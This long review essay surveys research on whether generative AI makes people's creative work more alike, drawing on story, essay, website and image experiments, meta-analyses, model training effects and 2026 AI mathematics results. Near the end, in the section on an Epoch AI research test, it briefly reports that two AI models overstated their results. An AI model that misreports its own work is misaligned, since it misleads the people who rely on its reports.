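Another 600 people each rated six stories from 1 to 9, without knowing that some writers could use AI. The novelty score was the average of their ratings for how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

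| Compared with stories written without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group's stories, as a share of the range among stories written without AI | +10.7% | +8.9% |

The gains were modest, with the 8.1% rise in novelty equal to about 0.3 of a point on the nine-point scale. They were also uneven. Before writing, everyone had listed ten words as different from each other as possible, a common test of inventiveness. People with low scores gained the most. When they could get five ideas from AI, readers rated their stories 10.7% more novel and up to 26.6% better written. People with high scores hardly gained at all. AI lifted the weaker stories to about the level of the stronger ones, and there was no sign that it made the best stories better.

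The third row of the table comes from semantic distance. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Any two short adventure stories get similar scores, and the stories written without AI spanned only about 8 points from the most typical to the least. AI raised similarity by less than one point, about a tenth of that range.

The AI-assisted stories were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than stories by people who had seen none, so the writers were anchored to what the model gave them. But anchoring makes different people's work alike only if the ideas they are given resemble each other. If GPT-4 had given one writer a mutiny, another a ghost ship and a third a castaway, all three could have stuck closely to their ideas and written very different stories. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*,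 a 2026 review, distinguishes anchoring from similarity between people for a similar reason, because the first happens in one person's thinking and the second across many people's work. Offering more ideas made little difference, since the stories of people who could get five were almost as alike as those of people who could get one.

The experiment compared help from AI with no help. A story idea from a friend might also have improved the weaker stories, and a hundred friends would probably have suggested more varied plots than one model generated.

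### When using AI pays for each writer but not for all

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by making a certain choice but everyone is worse off if they all make it. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains by catching more, but the fish run out if every boat does so.

Suppose ten writers sell sea stories to the same readers, and each story earns 10 points when nobody uses AI. An AI idea makes a story more appealing and earns its writer 2 extra points. But the AI's plots are alike, so each AI-assisted story makes readers a little more tired of sea stories and takes half a point from each of the ten writers.

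| | None of the other nine uses AI | All of the other nine use AI |
|---|---|---|
| You write without AI | 10 | 5.5 |
| You write with AI | 11.5 | 7 |

Each of the ten writers earns 1.5 points more by using AI, whatever the others do. So they all use it, and each earns 7 points instead of the 10 they would earn if none of them did. No writer can fix this by stopping alone, because that writer would earn only 5.5 points.

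The result depends on whose stories lose value when stories become more alike. Suppose readers tire only of the AI's plots, and not of sea stories in general. A writer who avoids AI then still earns 10 points, while a writer who uses it earns 12 minus half a point for every AI-assisted story. The fourth writer to adopt AI would earn 12 − 2 = 10, the same as without it, so there is no reason for more than three or four to use it. The other writers keep writing different stories because they would earn less if they switched to AI.

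I think the second version is closer to how people buy novels, since a reader who is bored with one kind of plot can usually find another. The first may be closer to markets where buyers can't easily tell products apart before paying. The experiment can't show which is right, because its readers saw only six stories each, which gave them little chance to tire of a recurring plot, and its novelty ratings don't measure the harm that creates the dilemma.

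Incentives also don't explain everything the writers did. The most inventive writers asked for AI ideas as often as everyone else, although they gained almost nothing from them. They may just have been curious about the AI. But if inventive people do the same outside the experiment, their work will become more alike without becoming much better.

### Essays and websites

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience to produce 300 short essays on questions such as what students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the language model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on people's feedback. When using a model, writers could press a key to see five suggested continuations, then accept one or ignore them all.

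Both models wrote about a third of the text, but only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written alone. The amount of help from AI therefore can't be what matters most. The difference must come from the text the two models suggested, which the next section covers.

The sentences the writers composed themselves were no more alike when they had AI. But in the brick experiment by Lai and colleagues, people's own ideas did become more alike. This may be because the essay writers already had an opinion about school, and few people have one about bricks.

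*One Tool, One Taste?* describes another early study, in which Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that people who used ChatGPT came up with ideas that were less distinct than those of people who used another creativity aid. This makes it less likely that the effect comes from having help of any kind.

Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025), in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, analysed 2,200 college admissions essays. Real applicants wrote some of them before ChatGPT came out, according to Apeejay News' *AI essays less diverse than student writing*. GPT-4 wrote the others in answer to the same questions. To compare the two sets, the researchers introduced the diversity growth rate, which measures how much variety each additional essay adds to the pool.

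As a simplified example, suppose the question asks about overcoming a challenge, every applicant has faced a different one, and a model picks one at random from a list of 20.

| Essays in the pool | Different challenges if applicants write them | Different challenges if the model writes them (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 19.9 |

Each applicant's essay adds one new challenge. Each of the model's first five essays adds about 0.9, but each one between the 20th and the 100th adds less than 0.1, because the model has few new challenges left to add. The difference is hardly noticeable with five essays but very large with a hundred.

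Real essays don't come with a list of challenges, so the researchers measured variety by the meaning of the texts. They found a similar pattern, with each human essay adding two to eight times as much variety as each GPT-4 essay across the three studies. The gap widened as the pool of essays grew, and changing the instructions and the model's settings didn't close it.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks* (2024) reports a less extreme version of this curve. Ten answers from a language model were collectively as creative as eight to ten people, but beyond that, it took two more answers to match one more person. Judging by these figures, the model starts to repeat itself but still produces new ideas.

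An important weakness of the essay study is that none of its writers had help from AI. GPT-4 wrote its essays from scratch, with no personal experiences to draw on. An applicant who looked after her younger brother would presumably tell the model, and her essay would be about him. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), most research on the variety of AI text has this problem, because it compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. In a later experiment described in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students used AI either to revise an old admissions essay or to write a new one. The revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones, but both had less variety of ideas than the originals.

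People usually do let AI make nearly all of a website. For *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho studied 73 sites that graduate students had built, mostly by describing what they wanted to an AI. Each student worked for a different real business, such as a taco truck, a wedding photographer or a school in India. The marking scheme rewarded original design and warned against a generic AI look.

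Software then scored how similar screenshots of the homepages were, with 100 meaning identical. The average pair scored 23, but the typical site had at least one closer match, with a score of 49. Another program sorted 64 of the 73 sites into six styles. Twenty-one businesses, including two IT firms and a barber, had the most common style, a banner above a grid of identical cards. The count of six is uncertain because other settings of the program gave anywhere from three to twelve styles. A measure that doesn't require sorting the sites gave an effective number of about 12 designs.

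The students didn't seem to notice. Nine of them recorded themselves thinking aloud while they built their sites, and only 3.4% of their 440 spoken judgements concerned originality. Students who said in a survey that they felt more in control of the process had not made more unusual sites.

However, the study had no group that built sites by hand, so we can't tell how much of the sameness came from AI. Small businesses' websites were alike long before generative AI, and Boussioux and colleagues mention earlier research that found websites becoming more similar after 2007, partly because designers shared code libraries. The students also had the same teacher, examples and marking scheme. The paper contrasts the 12 designs with an effective number of about 22 kinds of business, but a bakery and a café could reasonably have the same layout.

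### How large is the effect?

The best overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis by De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, which combined the results of 19 studies comparing people working with AI to people working without it. The studies gave 61 effect sizes because many measured more than one thing. Treating the 61 as independent would let a study with ten results count ten times, so they used a three-level model, which separates variation due to chance, variation between results within one study, and variation between studies.

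The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work made with AI was more alike by 0.334 standard deviations. The effect was statistically significant and held up when the researchers varied the analysis. They found no sign that it arose because studies with striking results are easier to publish.

If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a typical piece of AI-assisted work is more similar to other people's work than about 63% of unassisted pieces are. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. If you picked one piece of each kind at random, the AI-assisted one would have the higher similarity score about 59% of the time. This difference is too small for a teacher to tell from similarity alone which pupils had used AI.

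De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that an effect this subtle still matters because so many people use similar systems. That doesn't follow automatically. If AI makes 5% of stories into duplicates, the other 95% are still there, whether there are a hundred stories or a million. But the example of the 20 challenges shows how their argument could be right. Any two of the model's essays have a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a challenge, however many essays there are, so the average similarity stays low and constant while the number of missing ideas grows. Most experiments measure something like average similarity in fairly small groups, so they could understate what happens when millions of people use one model. The widening gap between human and GPT-4 essays is the best evidence that this is a real possibility, although GPT-4 wrote its essays by itself rather than helping people write them.

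Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that AI's tendency to make people's work more alike was strongest when they had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker for open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan attributes this to people leaning more on the AI's predictable suggestions when they have a specific problem.

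Another explanation is that specific problems have fewer good answers. If thirty people are asked how to make buses run on time and AI leads twenty of them to suggest bus lanes, that may be because bus lanes work. Some of the convergence in Go was towards better play, and a city might be better off with twenty proposals for bus lanes than with thirty different bad ideas. Measuring similarity doesn't show whether people agreed on a good answer or failed to think of others.

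De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's work stays more alike after they stop using AI, though this evidence comes from only a few studies. It fits the small gap that Liu and colleagues found a month after students had last used ChatGPT.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger effect, with AI reducing the variety of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). But this estimate comes from only six results in four studies, and those results varied far more than chance would explain. Leaving out the most extreme result lowers the estimate to 0.66. One of the four studies also seems to have compared people's stories with stories that models wrote alone, which isn't a test of AI as a helper. I would trust the newer, smaller estimate more.

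Holzner and colleagues also estimated from 21 results that people's work was 0.27 standard deviations more creative with AI (interval 0.02 to 0.53). This average gain is about as large as the loss of variety in the newer meta-analysis, but less certain. Nearly all of it came from people without special expertise, whose work was 0.65 standard deviations more creative. Academics and business people had no detectable gain, and neither did the inventive writers in the story experiment.

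### Short tasks, one prompt and older models

Doshi and Hauser give several reasons why their result might not carry over to other kinds of writing. They suspect that the effect would be weaker for longer work. A three-sentence idea is a big part of an eight-sentence story, but it would be a tiny part of a novel, and the novelist would still have thousands of choices to make.

This is probably right if AI supplies only the opening idea. But according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), most experiments have used AI as an assistant, whereas newer systems can do much of the writing themselves. A novelist who has AI draft every chapter leaves far more choices to it than the people who pressed a button for a premise did. The effect could be larger for long works, as the evidence from the websites suggests.

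A more serious objection is that every writer's ideas came from the same prompt. A hundred people who ask a model for "a story about an adventure on the open seas" will probably get similar stories. In practice, writers can choose their own prompts and ask for something more specific, such as a story about a deaf lighthouse keeper in Cornwall in 1910.

Ghods, Liu and colleagues, in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, tested a version of this idea on stories from Reddit. Models given only a short prompt wrote stories that were less varied in style than people's. The difference disappeared when the models also had a little context, such as the beginning of someone's story, and random material worked as well as a human opening. They call this a "cold-start problem", meaning that models are repetitive mainly when they have little context.

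This was a student class project, and Ghods and colleagues say they wrote it to be provocative. It also tested models writing alone, not people using them. Still, the idea is plausible, and if it is right, the story experiment measured something close to the worst case. The websites are evidence against it, because the students wrote their own requests for their own businesses and many of the results still looked alike. A later section discusses whether better ways of using AI can restore variety.

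The models are also old. Padmakumar and He used models from 2020 and 2022, and Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4. But better models don't necessarily help people more. In Holzner and colleagues' data, people gained more from GPT-3.5 than from the stronger GPT-4. The data included too few studies to compare the models' effects on variety.

### Do similarity scores measure ideas or style?

Suppose one applicant writes about burning bread in her grandmother's kitchen and another about losing at chess to his uncle. Both ask AI to polish their essays, and both essays now open with a vivid moment and end with the lesson that failure is a patient teacher. A program that measures semantic distance will probably rate the polished essays as more alike than the drafts. But the subjects haven't changed, so it's unclear whether the ideas have become less varied or only the style.

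Ghods and colleagues point out that the usual similarity scores rely on programs that turn texts into points, and that these programs respond to wording and sentence structure as well as meaning. Some of the measured homogenisation may therefore be only a shared way of writing.

Padmakumar and He had another language model summarise each essay as a list of plain points, so that all the lists were in the same style, then counted how many points were distinct. At one setting, 79% of the points were distinct when people wrote alone, 78% with GPT-3 and 74% with InstructGPT. The share was lowest with InstructGPT at every setting they tried. The fall is small, but it is hard to attribute to style.

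Other evidence suggests that AI can make people's ideas more alike while making their vocabulary more varied. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues (2026), in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared admissions essays by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. In three controlled experiments, using AI caused the same two changes. If AI only made people write in the same style, we would expect their vocabulary to become more uniform too. However, a shared structure or tone could still account for part of the fall in the measured variety of ideas.

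This study also raises doubts about the gain in novelty in the story experiment. Raters judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative because their vocabulary was more varied, even though their ideas were less varied. The mistake is understandable, because varied words and varied ideas usually go together in human writing. Doshi and Hauser's readers also found the AI-assisted stories better written, so better prose may account for part of the 8% gain in novelty. This can't explain the rise in novelty in Go, which was measured by counting moves rather than by asking for people's impressions. But for writing, the evidence that AI makes individual work more novel may be weaker than the evidence that it reduces variety.

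*The convergence paradox* explains that collective diversity is a statistic about a set of texts, so even a perfect measure of ideas would describe the work and not the people who made it. Thirty people who accept the same plot from a chatbot may have thirty other plots in their heads, so similar stories are not enough to conclude that AI makes people think alike. However, the plots they didn't write add nothing to the amount of new work that gets made.

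## Why do models suggest similar ideas, and can they produce anything new?

In the essay experiment, suggestions from InstructGPT made people's essays more alike, while those from GPT-3 did not. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further, so the extra training seems the likely cause.

### From likely words to likely ideas

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. After each prediction, they adjust the model slightly so that it gives the actual next word a higher probability. The finished model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and words that often followed similar passages get high ones. Because the model produces ideas word by word, some ideas also become much more likely than others.

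The software writes by drawing each word at random according to these probabilities. Very unlikely words can turn a passage into nonsense, so developers usually limit the draw. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely words. At a top-p of 0.9, the software draws only from the most likely words, keeping just enough of them to cover 90% of the probability.

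A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. So developers train it on example conversations (instruction tuning) and then on people's judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training).

Suppose a model has only five ideas for a children's story. If the example answers and the human judges lean towards familiar plots, the further training might multiply the dragon story's chances by four and the kitten and robot stories' chances by two. The chances must still add up to 100%, so the other two stories become less likely.

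| Story idea | After pretraining | After further training | What users get at a top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dragon is afraid of fire | 40% | 60% | 64% |
| A lost kitten finds its way home | 25% | 19% | 20% |
| A robot learns to make friends | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| A girl's shadow goes on strike | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| A shop sells Tuesdays by the kilo | 5% | 2% | 0% |

Two people who ask for an idea have a 28% chance of getting the same one from the first version and a 48% chance from the last. A hundred people would almost certainly get all five ideas between them from the first version, but they can't get more than three from the last. Real software applies the cut-off to each word, not to whole ideas, so unusual plots don't disappear this neatly. The shadow story still has a 4% chance before the cut-off, so a different setting or request could bring it back.

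### Which stage narrows the range?

Researchers have tended to attribute the similarity of models' answers to the later stages of training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this on models whose developers publish a copy after each stage. They asked each copy the same 100 open-ended questions, repeating each question 50 times. Answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, and preference training made them only slightly more so.

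The raw models had many of the same habits. Fortier and colleagues gave three of them the start of a sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the models compared time to many things, from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, as a chatbot might, Meta's Llama model chose a river 87% of the time and the other two mostly chose a thief. The researchers had not retrained the models, so these preferences must have come from pretraining alone.

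Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach Llama a new metaphor. They added one example of "time is a sandwich" to a training set of about a thousand, and the model still compared time to a river. When they added one example of a comparison the model already made often, that comparison became far more common. They conclude that instruction tuning reveals and strengthens existing preferences but doesn't introduce new ones. This slightly overstates the result, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor when it appeared five to seven times in the training data. That is under 1% of the examples, so a few examples may be enough to change a model's habits.

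*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found a similar pattern with questions such as "Name a tree". For one open model, 23% of the raw version's answers matched the answer that most models give. This rose to 54% after instruction tuning and 58% after preference training. Some of the first rise happened because the raw model had not yet learned to answer questions.

Preference training narrows the range in some models, but these tests suggest it has a smaller effect than many people think. InstructGPT had been through both kinds of training, so the essay experiment can't separate their effects.

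### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

If each model tended to produce different ideas, writers could avoid sounding alike by using different chatbots. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would help in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each, then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

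For a typical request, one model's repeated answers had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Most of the models' metaphors about time compared it to a river.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two answers with different ideas would score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this with answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from a different set of 43 models. Pairs like "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" typically score about 0.7 because, although the ideas differ, both are short English sentences about time. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above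 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so part of the similarity is real and part comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the original claim that the time metaphors formed two groups, rivers and weavers. They sorted the answers from the 43 models by what each compared time to, and found that 90% mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving, with the rest spread over many rare comparisons. Among answers from 15 newer models, 80% mentioned a river. So the critics agree that one idea dominates, but disagree about how to describe the others.

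People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models might be copying us faithfully. To check, researchers need answers from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that most came from AI.

Parikh avoided this problem by using a survey from around 2004 in which American students each listed examples of a category. He compared their first answers with those of 105 models.

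| Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| "Tomato" for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| "Doctor" for an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| "United States" for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, compared with 36% for the students, and the models' share was higher in 18 of 20 categories. The main exception was countries, where most students named their own. Students from one country are less varied than people in general, so the true gap may be larger. The procedures also differed, since the students wrote long lists and the models gave one word.

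When asked to name a vegetable, the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and almost never "potato", even though "potato" is the more common word in English. Asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. They seem to have learned what a typical answer to each kind of question looks like, rather than simply choosing the most common word. This would also explain why a request for a creative story tends to produce a typical "creative" story.

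*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. In their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), 102 people and seven models from different companies listed unusual uses for objects such as a fork. The models' individual answers were about as original as the people's, but two models' lists were more alike than two people's, with an average semantic distance of 0.46 compared with 0.74. When the researchers counted only one-word answers, to rule out differences in phrasing, the distances were closer, at 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people.

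The researchers also compared several of Meta's models and found them hardly more alike than models from different companies. Asking a second company's chatbot for ideas may therefore add little variety. Raising the temperature made answers more varied but soon produced gibberish, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*.

Wenger told Dolan that most companies train their models on roughly the same internet text. Fortier and colleagues' tests of raw models support this explanation. The models came from three different organisations, and all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

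Similar training data can't fully explain why models suggest similar ideas. DeepSeek built two of its models on the same pretrained model and trained them further in different ways. Parikh found that one gave fairly conventional answers, while the other gave some of the most unusual answers of all 105 models. So developers have some control over how much variety users get.

It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different companies' lists of unusual uses fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Patel and colleagues did not control for length, and longer lists may look more alike because they have room for more of the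 same uses. Parikh found that models from four large developers had become more conventional over time, while some of Anthropic's recent models had become less so. These results suggest that models don't automatically become more varied as they improve.

### Pictures that drift towards lighthouses

Image generators also tend to produce certain kinds of picture. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, and the other model's description of it became the next prompt. They repeated this 100 times in each of 700 runs, with 100 different opening prompts and seven temperature settings.

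One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended in a luxurious red room with nobody in it. The others also drifted to stock scenes such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final pictures, which they call "visual elevator music", into 12 themes. The number of themes means little, because the same method found 14 or more when they analysed each temperature separately, and pooling the runs can't really reduce it. But runs with other pairs of models also drifted to stock scenes.

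Hintze blames the training pictures. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, he says they have in common "what we take pictures of". The task itself is another cause. The computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal points out in *'Visual elevator music'* (2026) that any caption leaves out details, whoever writes it, so only what is easy to describe survives many rounds. Psychologists have long known that stories also become simpler and more conventional when people retell them in a chain. Hintze and colleagues did not test a chain of people on the same pictures, so we can't tell how much worse the machines are.

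The experiment can't support Elgammal's further claim that cultural stagnation is "already happening", because nobody chose, rejected or changed a picture in any of the runs. It is evidence about what happens when models run without human intervention.

### Is recombination the problem?

All this could suggest that AI can only rearrange what it has seen. *Disembodied creativity in generative AI* attributes a version of this view to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who compares language models to enormous look-up tables that can return only combinations of what they contain. The article likens the tables to the library in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", which holds every possible book of a certain length.

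The comparison with Borges's library shows why combination isn't much of a limit. The library contains only rearrangements of the alphabet, but these include every short novel that anyone will ever write. Its readers despair because they can't find the good books among the nonsense. Even a thousand familiar ideas can be paired in almost half a million ways. The important questions are which combinations a model produces and who picks out the good ones.

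People mostly recombine familiar things too, so the critics' case depends on whether AI's combinations are more predictable than ours. Single ideas from AI mostly aren't more predictable. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* concludes that models beat the average person on most tests of coming up with many original ideas, although the best people still do better. The critics are right about large sets of ideas, as the answers about trees and forks show.

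A deeper objection is that AI can't produce what Boden called transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work claiming that language models can recombine and extend knowledge but can't redefine the space of possible ideas. In the paper's own experiment, five models gave similar solutions to design problems, even with prompts based on methods for escaping obvious ideas. This is evidence that the models are predictable, but it doesn't show that a model could never change a field's rules.

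Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that sameness could help people produce new ideas. He expects AI to express specialised knowledge in standard forms that outsiders can understand, which would let people in one field borrow from another. For example, an architect in Seoul could more easily reuse a support system from a building in Berlin if AI tools had given both designs a similar style. He thinks variety would fall at first and new combinations would appear later, but only if people actively choose and combine what AI gives them instead of accepting it as it is.

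Making specialised skills easier to access may help people produce new ideas. Kinect gave researchers from many fields a standard way to capture movement, and newcomers used it to combine ideas from different fields. Jones's burden of knowledge theory also implies that people would innovate more if specialised knowledge were easier to borrow.

But standard forms don't require standard ideas. Shipping containers made trade cheaper because they had the same shape but held different goods. If they all held the same goods, nobody would have a reason to ship them. Similarly, AI could help an architect by explaining an unfamiliar design in plain language without making designs more alike. If the ideas in those designs became the same, she would have less to borrow from them.

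Ghafouri proposes a framework but doesn't test it. He says the framework would be false if novelty fell and never recovered, or rose without falling first. But he doesn't say how long the recovery should take, so a defender could always reply that a decline was only the first phase.

### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics provides much better evidence that AI can produce something new, because a proof of an open problem is new to everyone. Three results from autumn 2026 are good examples.

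The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow, and whether a smooth flow could ever reach infinite speed was a famous unsolved problem. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof.

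The origin of the agents' method is disputed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months couldn't have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force, according to the mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

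If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents carried out an approach that came from elsewhere and deserve less credit for the idea, though the theorem was new either way.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every transformation in a broad class on infinite-dimensional spaces must map some smaller part of the space into itself, as a spinning globe does with its axis. Claude's paper constructs one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) says that an internal model found the argument, and that Anthropic's researchers and computer proof checkers then confirmed it.

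The third result is a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect a network, such as the least cable needed to link a group of towns. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published it in November, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying the method.

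These results refute the claim that AI can't produce anything new. Every proof combines known facts and rules of logic, so dismissing these results as recombination would mean dismissing all of mathematics. In Boden's terms, the results look more like exploration than transformation because people had already posed the questions, but most celebrated human science does too.

### Why a proof may be easier to find than a good story

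A model that tends to answer "oak" can still solve a famous problem, partly because a mathematician can check the answer. If a single attempt at a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, and 50,000 have a 99% chance. A proof checker can then find the one that works. Attempts by copies of one model won't be fully independent, so the real odds are worse, but more attempts still improve them.

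If one story idea in 10,000 were brilliant, nobody could find it the way a proof checker finds a valid proof. A person would need more than 800 hours to read them all at five minutes each, and another reader might choose a different one. Bennett Miller worked a little like a proof checker when he chose the pictures for his exhibition, but he judged them by his own taste.

Checkable answers also help in training, because developers can reward a model for a correct proof even if the approach looks strange to people. For stories, they have to rely on what people like, which can reward familiar work. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer to open-ended questions, and the raters often disagreed. Where they did, the scores given by AI judges matched the average rating less well. This may be partly statistical, because answers that divide people tend to have middling averages, and similar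 scores are harder to rank. But even an AI judge that predicted the average perfectly would score a story that most people quite like above one that a few people love.

A theorem also needs only one proof, so readers lose nothing if two companies' models find the same one. But ten thousand copies of the dragon story would make a library worse, even if the story was good.

Software can check parts of some creative work. A program can count the syllables in a sonnet or look for contradictions in a detective story's timetable, so AI may become inventive within those limits. Software can't check whether the sonnet is moving or the mystery is interesting.

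However, models don't always find a good answer, even when answers can be checked. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI that would match a recent human one they hadn't seen. Anyone can measure whether such a method works. But after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

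One reason may be that the models had to run an experiment to test each guess about a training method, so they couldn't try nearly as many. A program can check a step in a proof with very little computation. The newer models' results also suggest that a model can know an idea without being able to make it work, which is close to Chiang's view of art.

This test doesn't show that AI is incapable of original research. It involved only two models and one task, and most human researchers would also fail if asked to match a particular recent discovery in their field. The mathematical results, by contrast, are biased in AI's favour, because companies announce the problems their models solve and we rarely hear how many they failed to solve.

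### Can thousands of agents replace collaborators?

The Navier–Stokes result also complicates the claim that AI removes collaboration. About 10,000 agents worked on it, far more than the number of people in nearly any research team. If people use AI this way, they may collaborate less with one another while AI agents collaborate much more.

AI agents can provide some of what a team provides. They can divide a large task, and each can work on a part without spending years learning the rest. In mathematics they can also build safely on one another's results, because a proof checker can reject a mistake before anyone relies on it, even if no colleague is willing to disagree.

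But copies of one model don't bring different ideas to the task, as the people who brainstormed separately did. If 10,000 agents used the narrowed model with five story ideas, they would still suggest only three. Adding agents from other companies might not help much, because their models give similar answers. In a small example of this kind of collaboration, Hintze and colleagues had two AI systems work together on an open-ended task with no check on the result, and the systems ended up producing lighthouses.

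Large groups of agents are therefore best suited to replacing collaborators who divide up the work or supply knowledge, especially when the results are easy to check. They are a much weaker substitute for a colleague who would have suggested something different. People also still collaborated on some of the mathematics. Buckmaster worked with Alpöge, and three people checked and simplified the algorithm that GPT-6.2 Astra had found. A company that announces a result by thousands of agents may still have relied on a few people discussing which problem to try.

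## Has published work become narrower since generative AI spread?

Most experiments on AI and creativity last minutes or days, and the researchers choose the task. Researchers have to examine published work to find out what happens when millions of people use AI for their own work.

Published records show when something changed much more clearly than why. Authors rarely say whether they used AI, and ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once, on 30 November 2022, so researchers can't compare people who had it with similar people who didn't. Other changes, such as those in how scientists published during and after the pandemic, could have produced the same patterns.

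### Are more scientists writing alone?

For decades, the share of papers with a single author fell as scientists specialised and worked in teams. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) asked whether generative AI has changed that trend. AI might make papers easier to produce and let teams grow even larger. It might also do the writing, coding and statistics that some researchers used to need co-authors for. Both could happen at once and leave the average number of authors about the same, so Matsui looked specifically at solo papers.

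The data covered more than 300 million works in 26 fields from 1990 to 2025, including 126 million articles in journals and conference proceedings. For each field, Matsui compared the trend in the share of solo papers from 2018 to 2021 with the trend from 2022 to 2025. If the share fell by one percentage point a year in the first period and by 0.2 points a year in the second, the trend would have changed by +0.8 points a year, although solo papers were still becoming rarer.

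The change was positive in 23 of the 26 fields, and in 22 of them it was larger than chance would explain.

| Field | Change in the yearly trend, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Engineering | +2.5 |
| Business and management | +1.9 |
| Mathematics, decision sciences, psychology and computer science | about +1.7 each |
| Physics and astronomy | 0.0 |
| Chemistry | −0.1 |
| Arts and humanities | −0.5 |

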